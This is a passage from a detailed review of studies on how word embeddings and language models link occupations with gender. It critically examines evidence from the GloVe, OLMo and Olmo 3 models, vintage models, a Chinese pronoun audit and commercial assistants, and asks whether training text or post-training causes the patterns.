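The team applied this formula to GloVe, a ready-made embedding computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. For 50 occupations, including physician, surgeon and nurse, the scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each occupation's workforce in 2015 BLS data. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), reports the same test with a different program and Google News text. The two sets of occupation scores correlated with each other at 0.88, so the result does not depend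 on one corpus or one method.

A correlation of 0.90 is strong evidence about the ranking of occupations, but it is no evidence about the overall level, because it would stay the same if every score moved the same distance towards the male side. Readers also can't tell from a score of 1.5 how many of the nurses in the text are women. The method also strengthens the pattern it measures. Caliskan and colleagues note that embedding programs amplify the signal in simple word counts, and that pilot experiments with raw counts gave much weaker results.

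Other researchers found weaker correlations. The last column below gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between occupations that a straight line accounts for.

| Embedding scores compared with | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| US workforce, 2015 (GloVe, 50 occupations) | 0.90 | 81% |
| US workforce, 2015 (Google News) | 0.71 | 50% |
| UK workforce (62 occupations) | 0.57 | 32% |

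The British figure comes from *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018). The three comparisons used different occupations and different formulas, so the country is only one possible reason for the lower number. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes this type of test because many studies use short word lists and no neutral words as a control.

The 2016 draft had "necessarily" in its title, but the published version did not. The later title fits the evidence better. Embeddings go through no post-training, so these tests could not show what happens when developers try to change a model's output.

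### A century of American text

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) compared nine embeddings, each built from American text of a single decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. They averaged the vectors for words meaning women into one point and the vectors for words meaning men into another. They scored each occupation by the difference between its distances to the two points, then compared the scores with census figures for the same decade.

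The average score across all occupations was on the male side throughout, but it moved steadily closer to neutral from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs rose. One straight line for all decades explained 24% of the variation, and adjusting for each decade separately raised this only to 30%, so a given score meant roughly the same share of women in early text as in late text. The fit was loose for individual occupations, and workforce shares explained about 12% of the differences in the weakest decade.

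Because the training method was the same for every decade, the differences between decades must come from the text. This is good evidence of cause, and better than a correlation in a single corpus, but we cannot tell from it what in the text changed. It may have been the workforce that writers described, their attitudes, or the mix of books and magazines in the corpus. The matching averages are also weaker evidence than they look, since many things in America rose between 1950 and 1990. Garg and colleagues add that print from 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes at the time.

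Text also seems to reflect more than who did which job. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were still closer to the male words than to the female words. The old habit of writing "he" for anyone of unknown sex could cause this, even if writers held no beliefs about particular occupations. In the modern Google News text, evenly split occupations were close to neutral.

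Garg and colleagues also compared the Google News scores with online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. Across occupations with both ratings and workforce data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the scores, and workforce shares explained 45%. Where the ratings differed from the workforce shares, the scores usually differed in the same direction.

Associations with ethnic groups also changed. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames in 1910 included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "inhibited" and "sensitive", which are milder but still stereotypes. Workforce share predicted associations with occupations less well for ethnicity than for gender, explaining 28% of the variation for Hispanic Americans and under 7% for Asian Americans. The team could not measure associations with Black Americans this way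 because their common surnames overlap too much with those of White Americans.

### Language models with a cut-off date

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen year. Unlike embeddings, these models can answer questions and write stories. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call them "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie* and credit the term to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

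| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | end of 1930 |

Even talkie was trained on less than a twentieth as much text as Olmo 3. Vintage models also exist in other languages, including the Polish ones in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on text from before 1918, and a classical Chinese one in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

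Göttlich, Loibner, Jiang and Voth built Ranke-4B for research in the humanities and social sciences. SourceForge's *history llms*, a copy of the project's page, describes such models as "aggregate witnesses" to the textual culture of their era. The developers ask readers to imagine interviewing thousands of educated people from 1913 about subjects such as peace, gender roles and empire. When asked about the gravest dangers to peace, the 1913 model responds with tensions in the Balkans or the ambitions of Austria and Germany.

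The date of the text clearly affects that answer, but this is weak evidence about occupations. People argued openly in print about the Balkans, whereas the sex given to an unnamed doctor depends on small habits of wording. A model could reproduce the arguments of 1913 without reproducing those habits to the same degree.

A maid or a village midwife in 1913 rarely published anything, so a model trained on text from that period would learn about her mainly from what other people wrote. Its answers about women's work would reflect the views of the educated people who published, which may differ greatly from those of the women who did the work.

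A model's training text can be much older than its cut-off date. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) makes this point about talkie, whose corpus ends in 1930. TypewriterLM's corpus runs from 1700 to 1913. With equal amounts of text from each year, its average date would be about 1806. The real average is probably later, because publishers printed more as time went on. Even so, a model with a 1913 cut-off may describe the doctors of an earlier generation.

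Turning a vintage base model into a chatbot creates another difficulty, because modern people and software do the post-training. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's makers took example answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then used preference training with another language model as the judge. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares the chatbot to "an educated gentleman". Some of that manner may come from the etiquette manuals, and if the judge was a modern model, its preferences may also have shaped the answers.

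Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to limit such leaks in TypewriterLM. They restricted the example answers to vocabulary found in historical documents and built a test of 2,344 events to check whether the model's knowledge stopped at its cut-off. The vocabulary restriction should keep out words like "astronaut", but it is less certain to keep out modern attitudes, which a writer can express in the vocabulary of 1913.

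The base versions avoid the problem. Talkie's makers also trained a modern base model with the same architecture and amount of computation as the 1930 one. A researcher could give both models "The doctor said that", along with similar sentences for many other occupations, and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". The most informative occupations would be those whose workforce has changed from mostly men to mostly women since 1930. If the corpus determines how occupations rank by the probability of "she", those occupations should rank higher in the modern model than in the 1930 one.

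Any difference would come from the text, but not necessarily from its date. A modern corpus usually contains many web pages, while an old one consists of scanned print with scanning errors. Models with cut-offs closer together would reduce this problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models trained on Wikipedia and news text, with cut-offs between 2011 and 2022. The type of text stays the same across the series, but the workforce changed little in that time. Women's share of US doctors rose by only about seven percentage points, and such a change might not show up in a small model's prediction of a single pronoun.

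### Text from other countries

Comparing countries usually means comparing languages as well. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* avoids this by using only English tweets from 100 days in 2018, sorted by the user's location. The researchers built embeddings for countries and US states and compared them with statistics such as women's share of state legislators. Related work with tweets from 143 countries found that gender associations within a given theme correlated with the relevant gender gaps. Using one language makes the comparison cleaner, but people who tweet in English from Japan or Brazil are hardly typical of those countries.

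*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* examines Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75. The study measured how much more strongly male words than female words were associated with careers rather than family, and with mathematics or science rather than the arts. These stereotypes were stronger in richer countries, so text from a more developed country does not necessarily have a smaller skew. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to translate their word lists and grammatical gender differs between languages.

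The most detailed evidence on full language models is a 2026 audit of two Chinese systems, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers wrote 20 Chinese sentences about work, such as one in which a senior member of an occupation mentors a new employee, and had the models fill a blank with the written pronoun for "he" or "she". They ran all 20 sentences 1,000 times for each of 72 occupations and compared the results with China's Sixth National Population Census.

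| Share of women | Census | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing personnel | 93% | 77% | 65% |
| Accountants | 73% | 68% | 92% |
| Cutting and sewing workers | 71% | 98% | 68% |
| Secondary school teachers | 50% | 31% | 40% |
| Physicians | 45% | 33% | 37% |
| Computer professionals | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| Security guards | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Average of 72 occupations | 47% | 41% | 44% |

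The researchers concluded that both models exaggerate the majority sex in each occupation and show too few women overall. The second conclusion is well supported for DeepSeek, whose share of women was below the census figure in 62 of the 72 occupations. But those 62 include 25 of the 29 occupations in which women are the majority, where exaggeration should have raised the share. The spread of DeepSeek's figures across occupations was also almost the same as in the census. Its results look more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each occupation's majority.

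Qwen's results fit the idea of exaggeration better. It raised women's share in 20 of the 29 female-majority occupations and lowered it in most of the male-majority ones, but it put women's share of nurses 28 points below the census figure. The audit's statistical tests could not flag that gap because, in female-majority occupations, they checked only for an excess of women.

The audit is less precise than its 2,880,000 answers make it look. The main runs used a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), so most of the variation must come from the 20 sentences and the order of the sentences and options. A different set of sentences might have produced different shares. The overall pattern held at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, so the temperature setting does not explain it, but the choice of sentences still might.

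Both Chinese models made physicians men more often than the census figures would predict, while all four chatbots in Menz and colleagues' study of doctor stories wrote a higher share of women than the US physician workforce has. Differences between Chinese and American text may not explain the contrast, because the Chinese test forced a choice of pronoun while the other asked for a story, and the developers' post-training differed in ways that outsiders can't see. The census is also an old reference for models of the 2020s, since it dates from 2010.

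A result from the first section weakens the national explanation. Che and colleagues found that a Qwen model wrote women in about 79% of its stories, while Qwen used "she" 44% of the time in the Chinese audit. The versions and occupations may not match, but a gap of 35 points within one company's model family suggests that the task, the language or the later training can matter more than the developer's country. The Chinese researchers do not settle on a cause. Identifying it would require access to a model's training text, as in the study that traced the open Dolma corpus into the OLMo model.

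## From the Dolma corpus to the OLMo model: tracing job stereotypes

Outsiders can compare OLMo, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, with its training text because its developers also released that text, the Dolma corpus of about three trillion tokens. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared women's share of 220 occupations in Dolma and in the output of OLMo 7B. That share was even smaller in the base model's output than in the corpus, but much larger in the output of the post-trained versions.

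The base model's result is puzzling because the training loss penalizes exaggerating a skew as well as understating it. Either training left the model some way from the optimum, or the study's measures of the corpus and the output were not quite comparable.

### How the researchers counted men and women

To measure the corpus, the researchers searched Dolma for the name of each occupation and drew a sample of 100,000 documents. They then counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job, using a list of 15 male words, including "he", "his", "husband" and "nephew", and a similar list of female words. If the sentences about locksmiths contained 300 female words and 700 male ones, women's share for that job would be 30%.

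To measure the model, they wrote 23 openings for it to continue. Thirteen were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", five praised the worker, and five criticized them. They ran each opening with four settings for picking words: plain random draws at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.7, and two methods that rule out unlikely words. They generated 50 texts for each combination, for a total of 220 × 23 × 4 × 50 = 1,012,000 texts per model.

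The researchers tested three models, which brings the total to just over three million texts. OLMo 7B is the base model. OLMo 7B SFT also learned from example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct learned from example answers and then from preferences between answers. The researchers kept a text only if its gendered words were all female or all male.

### The stereotype score

The study's main score measures how far each job is from a reference distribution. Write *f* and *m* for the female and male shares of the gendered words, and *r* for the corresponding reference shares. The score is half the sum of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

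d = ½ (|f − r_f| + |m − r_m|)

Thaler and colleagues used an even split as the reference. For the invented locksmiths, the score is ½ (|0.3 − 0.5| + |0.7 − 0.5|), or 0.20. Scores against this reference range from 0 to 0.5, the score for a job whose gendered words all refer to the same sex. A job with 70% female words also scores 0.20, because the score measures the size of a skew but not its direction.

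With this reference, a corpus that matched the Census figures in Menz and colleagues' study would score 0.38 for nurses and 0.32 for surgeons. A corpus in which half the nurses were men would score zero for nurses.

### From the corpus to the base model

Women had the larger share in only 28 of the 220 occupations in Dolma. The occupation with the highest share of women was homemaker, at 84.8%. Thaler and colleagues also compared the corpus with Bureau of Labor Statistics data and found that Dolma underrepresents women relative to the US workforce.

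The table shows the stereotype score for the 220 jobs and for some of the sectors the researchers grouped them into. The figures in parentheses are percentage-point changes in women's share relative to the corpus.

| Sector | Dolma | Base model | After example answers | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 (−7.3) | 0.28 (+4.9) | 0.23 (+10.0) |
| Computer and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 (−5.7) | 0.01 (+18.5) | 0.18 (+46.6) |
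| Installation and repair | 0.27 | 0.40 (−14.1) | 0.27 (−3.4) | 0.18 (+7.1) |
| Life and social science | 0.24 | 0.28 (−5.4) | 0.22 (+31.6) | 0.31 (+51.8) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 (−12.6) | 0.22 (+19.1) | 0.31 (+37.0) |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 (−5.6) | 0.24 (+3.4) | 0.27 (+18.2) |
| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 (+2.7) | 0.25 (+11.2) | 0.33 (+29.3) |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 (−8.5) | 0.21 (+10.5) | 0.25 (+27.1) |

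The sector scores hide differences between jobs. Homemaker, one of four jobs in the cleaning sector, scores about 0.35 in the corpus, so the average of the four jobs' scores could not be below 0.087. The published score for the sector is 0.02. The researchers seem to have averaged women's shares within each sector before measuring the distance from an even split, which lets jobs that skew male offset jobs that skew female.

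Women's share in the base model's texts correlated strongly with their share in Dolma. But the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.35, and women's share fell in every sector except cleaning. In construction, it fell from about 13% to 7%, and in personal care from about 58% to 52%. If the base model had only exaggerated each job's majority, women's share in personal care would have risen, so the model must also have shifted towards men in general.

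The sampling method does not explain the change. The type of opening and the sampling setting together accounted for less than 3% of the variation in women's share, and the base model's output was still skewed with plain random sampling.

### After post-training

The base model's average score was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the corpus. The score fell to 0.21 after training on example answers, then rose to 0.25 after preference training. Although this final score matches that of the corpus, most jobs lean male in the corpus, while OLMo 7B Instruct overrepresented women in most occupations.

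For healthcare practitioners, a group that includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, the scores rise from 0.09 to 0.20, 0.22 and 0.31, but the first two lean male and the last two lean female. The score of 0.09 means that about 41% of the gendered words were female, and the base model's 0.20 means about 30%. For the last two scores, the female share is about 72% and 81%.

Adding the signed changes to 41% gives about 28%, 60% and 78%. These figures confirm the shift towards women, but the one for the middle stage, OLMo 7B SFT, is 12 points lower than its score. This may be because the score formula counts gendered words, whereas the signed changes are based on the share of whole texts.

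Post-training raised the odds of a woman more in some sectors than in others. Going by the scores, the odds in OLMo 7B Instruct were about two and a half times the corpus odds in construction, six times in healthcare and twelve times in life and social science. A uniform preference for "she" would not explain such different increases. The odds rose least in traditionally male jobs, which is why Thaler and colleagues concluded that the stereotype of these jobs partly survived.

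#### The data behind the change

Thaler and colleagues also looked briefly at the data used in post-training. In the Tulu 2 SFT mixture, which supplied the example answers, 39% of the gendered associations with occupations were female and 61% male. The male share was 72% in computing and mathematics, while associations with installation and repair were 52% female.

These answers were more balanced than Dolma, so learning from them should have raised women's share, but not by as much as it rose. In the example answers, 28% of the associations with computing and mathematics jobs were female, so imitating them would have brought the model up to 28% at most. OLMo 7B SFT instead made women about 36% of these workers by the signed change and about half by the score. The model may have generalized from something else in the answers, such as a style that favors women in descriptions of people.

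In the preference data, UltraFeedback, both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned male, with average imbalances of 12.8% and 20.4%. Preference training rewards the difference between the two sets, so it can lead a model to produce a larger share of women than either set contains. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from stereotypes, but they did not test this by retraining it without those answers.

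The prompts also differed between the base model and the other two. The researchers gave the base model unfinished sentences to continue because it answered requests incoherently. They gave the later versions requests, such as one for the profile of a person who works as a plumber. Part of the apparent effect of the example answers may therefore come from the change in prompts. OLMo 7B SFT and OLMo 7B Instruct received the same requests, so the further rise between them, from 10.5 to 27.1 points above the corpus, is better evidence that preference training favored women. That rise also fits the one Gadhia and colleagues found in Olmo 3.

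### Did the base model really exaggerate?

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplified the skew in its training text. The average difference of 8.5 points is not large, and several features of the method could produce at least part of it.

A gendered word near a job title may refer to someone other than the worker. The sentence "The nurse told him that his father was awake" adds three male words to the count for nurses without indicating the nurse's sex. Sentences about patients, customers and children pull a job's count towards the general mix of men and women in the corpus. In the model's texts, the worker is usually the main character, so more of the gendered words refer to the worker. Some of the 220 job titles, such as "model" and "driver", also have common meanings unrelated to work.

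Discarding mixed texts can also create amplification by itself. Suppose every text mentions two people, and each is independently a woman with probability *f*. Among the texts that mention only one sex, the share with women is

f² / (f² + (1 − f)²)

With *f* at 41%, as for healthcare practitioners in Dolma, this gives 33%. The filter removes eight percentage points without any change in how often the model writes about women. The real effect is probably smaller, because a short text about a doctor may refer to the same doctor throughout. Thaler and colleagues describe no such filter for the corpus sentences, so it affected only the model's side of the comparison.

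The strongest reason for doubt comes from research on images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures generated by Stable Diffusion with those in its public training set. Across 62 occupations, the generated pictures were on average 12.6 points further from an even split between men and women than the training pictures whose captions named the job. But people write captions differently from prompts. In the training set, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics mentioned the mechanic's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt like "A photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave sex out, which mostly accompany pictures of men.

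Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with better-matched captions.

| Training captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.6 |
| Captions that do not mention sex | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. The same mismatch probably affects the OLMo comparison. Sentences about "a female plumber" raise women's share in Dolma, but they hardly affect what the model predicts after "On a typical day, the plumber". A fairer test would use only corpus sentences in which the job comes before any gendered word. Until someone runs it, the OLMo 7B comparison is good evidence that a base model reproduces the ranking of occupations in its corpus, but only weak evidence that it amplifies the skew.

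### Changing the corpus and training again

Even a perfect correlation across 220 jobs would not prove that the counted sentences caused the model's choices. The jobs may also differ in other ways, such as how often text about them mentions children or machinery. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the text and retrain the model.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, the next generation of the model, on WinoBias. Each WinoBias sentence mentions two workers and one pronoun, and the model must identify which worker the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit the stereotype and pronouns that go against it. For each job on which a partly trained model showed this bias, they found the training documents that mentioned the job and replaced each stereotypical pronoun with its opposite. They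 then repeated that stretch of training with the edited text.

The bias fell in both model sizes the researchers tried, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs. It fell more in the smaller model, which has one billion parameters. Identical training runs gave slightly different results, so the researchers also retrained the models on the unedited text several times. These repeated runs make it unlikely that the fall was due to chance. An earlier experiment in *Pythia* (2023) also reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns in part of the training text, but late in training instead of early.

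These experiments show that pronouns in the corpus affect how a model links jobs with gender, but they do not show how much of the final model's skew those pronouns explain. Nadkarni and colleagues edited the text for only a brief early stretch of training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. They also changed pronouns anywhere in a document, including pronouns that did not refer to the worker.

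A parallel experiment on factual knowledge suggests that such co-occurrences are only part of the cause. Replacing documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", made the models answer fewer questions about those facts correctly. But their accuracy stayed at least 30 percentage points above what they would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Earlier documents or indirect links between words may account for the rest, and the same could be true of jobs.

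#### Retraining from the beginning

Small models take little enough compute that researchers can retrain them from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained a fill-in-the-blank model on about 100 million words, including children's books and film subtitles. Male terms made up 2.07% of this corpus and female terms 1.03%. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which balanced the corpus but made it 59% larger.

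Bias fell clearly in the model retrained on the balanced corpus, and this result held across four random starting points. To check whether the extra text was responsible, the researchers trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Its language skills suffered about as much, but its bias fell only slightly. Because of this control, the study is the clearest evidence here that the gender balance of a whole corpus matters.

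Bias depended on the corpus's toxicity as well as its balance. Removing all toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, reduced bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because that model introduced its own biases.

Trhlik and colleagues measured bias by averaging two benchmarks that cover several kinds of stereotype, so their results do not show how often such a model would portray plumbers or nurses as women. They also recommend testing a promising method on larger models before relying on it.

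#### Comparing 25 training corpora

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models that each had one billion parameters and differed only in their training text. One benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped version and measures how often a model assigns the stereotyped one a higher probability. A model with no preference would score 50%. On the sentence pairs about gender, the 25 models scored between 55.0% and 66.6%.

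Scores vary somewhat even when models learn from identical text. Ten smaller models that learned from the same corpus, but started from different random numbers and read the text in different orders, scored between 56.9% and 61.3%. The standard deviation was 1.3 points across these ten models and 2.8 points across models trained on different corpora. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in size and design, but it suggests that the choice of text affects the score.

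Removing the Reddit posts from Dolma, which produced one of the 25 corpora, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on two benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Quality filtering also had inconsistent effects. One filter raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. None of the 25 corpora eliminated the preference for gender stereotypes, though they were not designed to.

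Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the preferences followed word counts in the corpus. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If "nurse" appears in 1% of passages and "she" in 20%, we would expect both in 0.2% of passages by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.6%, that is three times the expected rate, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln 3, about 1.1. In both model families tested, the models tended to show stronger stereotypical preferences on sentences with stronger stereotypical associations in the corpus. This link was absent at the start of training and consistently present from step 2,000, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. It is a correlation, but it covers many kinds of stereotype and appears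 just when the models are learning to predict text.

A model's output depends on its training task as well as the corpus. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared pairs of models trained on the same data but for different tasks. Models that learned to fill in blanks chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than models that learned to predict the next word, mostly in place of female pronouns. Male pronouns were common in both kinds of model.

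### Tracing a biased answer to particular documents

Retraining shows what happens when many documents change, but repeating it for every document in Dolma would take far too much compute. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one document were missing from its training data, without retraining the model.

The method has been used for longer on word embeddings. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) reports that Brunet and colleagues used it in 2019 to find the documents most responsible for gender bias in an embedding, and that their estimates were highly accurate. An embedding is much simpler than a language model, so the same accuracy is harder to achieve with OLMo.

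*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the approach to models that have gone through post-training. The researchers asked dolly-v2-3b a question likely to provoke a stereotype, then traced the biased answer to documents in the original training corpus. To keep the computation manageable, they estimated part of it from about 0.33% of the corpus. This single example shows that the calculation is possible, but not that the documents it identified caused the answer.

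Such lists of documents may be unreliable. Nadkarni and colleagues cite research in which influence functions sometimes did no better than a keyword search at finding relevant documents, and other work in which influence functions gave high ranks to documents that did not contain the fact in question. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports a preferred claim. Removing the listed documents and retraining the model would test their influence directly, but would require the computation that influence functions are meant to avoid.

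## What post-training changes: more women, the same ranking of jobs

The first OLMo model underrepresented women before post-training and overrepresented them afterward, but traditionally male jobs still had the highest share of men. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer Olmo 3, and other researchers have found it in commercial assistants. The cause is harder to establish because the Olmo 3 base model already gave women a larger share of most jobs than they hold in the US workforce.

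### Olmo 3 at four stages

Gadhia and colleagues tested four versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model and the versions that followed training on example answers, on preferences and on verifiable rewards. They asked each version for narratives of at most 300 words about fictional workers in 15 occupations, covering each worker's skills, background, daily life and challenges. Half of the workers had a university education. The prompt did not include the worker's gender, but instructed the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity". The researchers used four temperatures and collected 20 narratives for each combination, 9,600 in total.

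Another language model then labeled each worker as male, female or neither. Counting pronouns would have missed many workers, because some narratives use the first person throughout. The researchers checked the labeling on another 9,600 narratives whose prompts stated the worker's gender. The label matched the stated gender in 90.5% of cases and was the opposite gender in 5.5%.

The odds of a female worker were 2.31 times the base model's odds after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training with verifiable rewards. Tripling the odds raises the share by less than a factor of three. If women were 40% of the workers in a job, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.14 gives 2.09, and the new share is 2.09 / (1 + 2.09), or about 68%. The share changes by far fewer percentage points in jobs that are almost entirely male or female,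 as these invented starting points show.

| Base model | After example answers | After preferences | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% women | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| 40% women | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| 90% women | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Occupation mattered far more than post-training. The table below gives the odds of a woman in selected jobs relative to the odds for an artist, with training stage, education and temperature held constant.

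| Occupation | Odds of a woman, relative to artist |
|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 |
| Nurse | 7.40 |
| Teacher | 2.29 |
| Doctor | 1.10 |
| Scientist | 0.84 |
| Engineer | 0.23 |
| Programmer | 0.14 |
| Mechanic | 0.016 |
| Carpenter | 0.006 |

The odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter, while all of post-training multiplied the odds of a woman by about three. The odds for doctors were statistically indistinguishable from those for artists. A university education doubled the odds that a person was a woman.

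Gadhia and colleagues also plot the share of women in each job at each training stage. These plots are better evidence than the odds ratios that the ranking of jobs survived post-training, because the most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female worker. The odds ratios can't show this by themselves. The statistical model gives each stage a single odds ratio for all 15 jobs, so it assumes that the odds of a female worker changed by the same factor in every job. The true factor may well differ between jobs, as it did in the first OLMo model.

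Compared with BLS data for 2025, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap widened at each stage. Some of these comparisons are rough because the BLS categories don't always match the jobs. The closest category to "entrepreneur", for example, was "Managers, all other". Gadhia and colleagues stress that they use the workforce as a reference point and do not think models should necessarily match it.

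The rise from the base model to the first post-trained version may be partly due to the prompts, because only the base model had to continue an unfinished text, as in the first OLMo study. Comparing the later versions with each other is safer. From the version trained on example answers to the final one, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.36, enough to move a job from 61% women to 68%. The margins of error are wide (1.72 to 3.11 for the first odds ratio and 2.14 to 4.62 for the last), so the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain than the three estimates suggest.

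Post-training increased the share of women, but the model still wrote about women and men differently. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's narratives about women were more varied in content than those about men. Post-training made the narratives about men considerably more varied. For women, the increase was small after training on example answers and not statistically significant at the later stages, so narratives about women ended up less varied than those about men.

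### Ten assistants and 106 occupations

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found a surplus of women outside the Olmo 3 family too, in stories written by ten assistants from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers asked each model to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation, and to include the character's full name. They did this in 75 separate conversations for each of 106 occupations, which gave 7,950 stories per model. Software inferred the character's gender from the name, and its answers matched the researchers' own labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

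Women typically made up 65% to just over 80% of the characters. Their share was at least 80% in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that share in only five. Jobs that people regard as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer, often became mostly female.

Chen and colleagues then compared the models' rankings of the jobs with one based on BLS data and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of job pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and a tau of 0.70 means that about 85% of the pairs are in the same order. The table shows six of the ten models.

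| Model | Women's share compared with BLS data (points) | Tau with BLS data | Tau with stereotype ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +14 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +20 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | +22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +29 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | +19 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +18 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All ten models ranked the jobs more like the stereotype ratings than like the labor data, but the differences are modest, and for GPT-4o the gap is only 0.03. The labor data is also coarser than the ratings. The BLS publishes one figure for "writers and authors", for example, while people in the 2003 study rated writers and authors separately. The labor data can't rank such pairs, which may lower its agreement with the models. Still, a consistent result across ten models is hard to dismiss, and Garg's team had found the same pattern in word embeddings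 built from Google News. Embeddings have no post-training, so the stereotyped ranking probably comes from the text.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a related pattern in the expertise that models express when a prompt names a demographic group and an occupation. Training on instructions generally raised these scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged.

Not every test of stories finds a large surplus of women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) covered 25 occupations and found a difference of only about 2% between the numbers of women and men overall. With the researchers' method for reducing bias, Claude gave 21 of the 25 occupations exactly 12 women and 12 men. If a coin toss decided each character's gender, only about one occupation in six would have an exact split. Claude seems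 to have balanced each set of stories as a whole, and this kind of balancing may explain the small overall difference. It was not possible in Chen's test, where every story came from a new conversation.

### The comparison with GPT-2 XL

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected for an old imbalance. To test whether post-training was responsible, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that predates today's post-training. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories.

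This is weak evidence about the cause. GPT-2 XL is far smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on older, different text, and either difference could explain the result. It also wasn't trained to follow requests, so a request for a story opening is an odd thing for it to continue. A fair test would use GPT-4o's own base model, which OpenAI has not released. The Olmo 3 base model weakens the argument further, because it also had no post-training and still favored women.

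*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) compares more closely related models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and their instruction-tuned versions. The models recommended jobs for people of different genders and nationalities. The instruction-tuned versions came closer to an even gender split, and Llama 3 Instruct came closest. However, the base models produced only about a tenth as many recommendations, so the two groups were not performing the task equally well. The result is evidence that post-training affects gender balance, but it does not explain why stories would include more women than men.

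### A base model that already favored women

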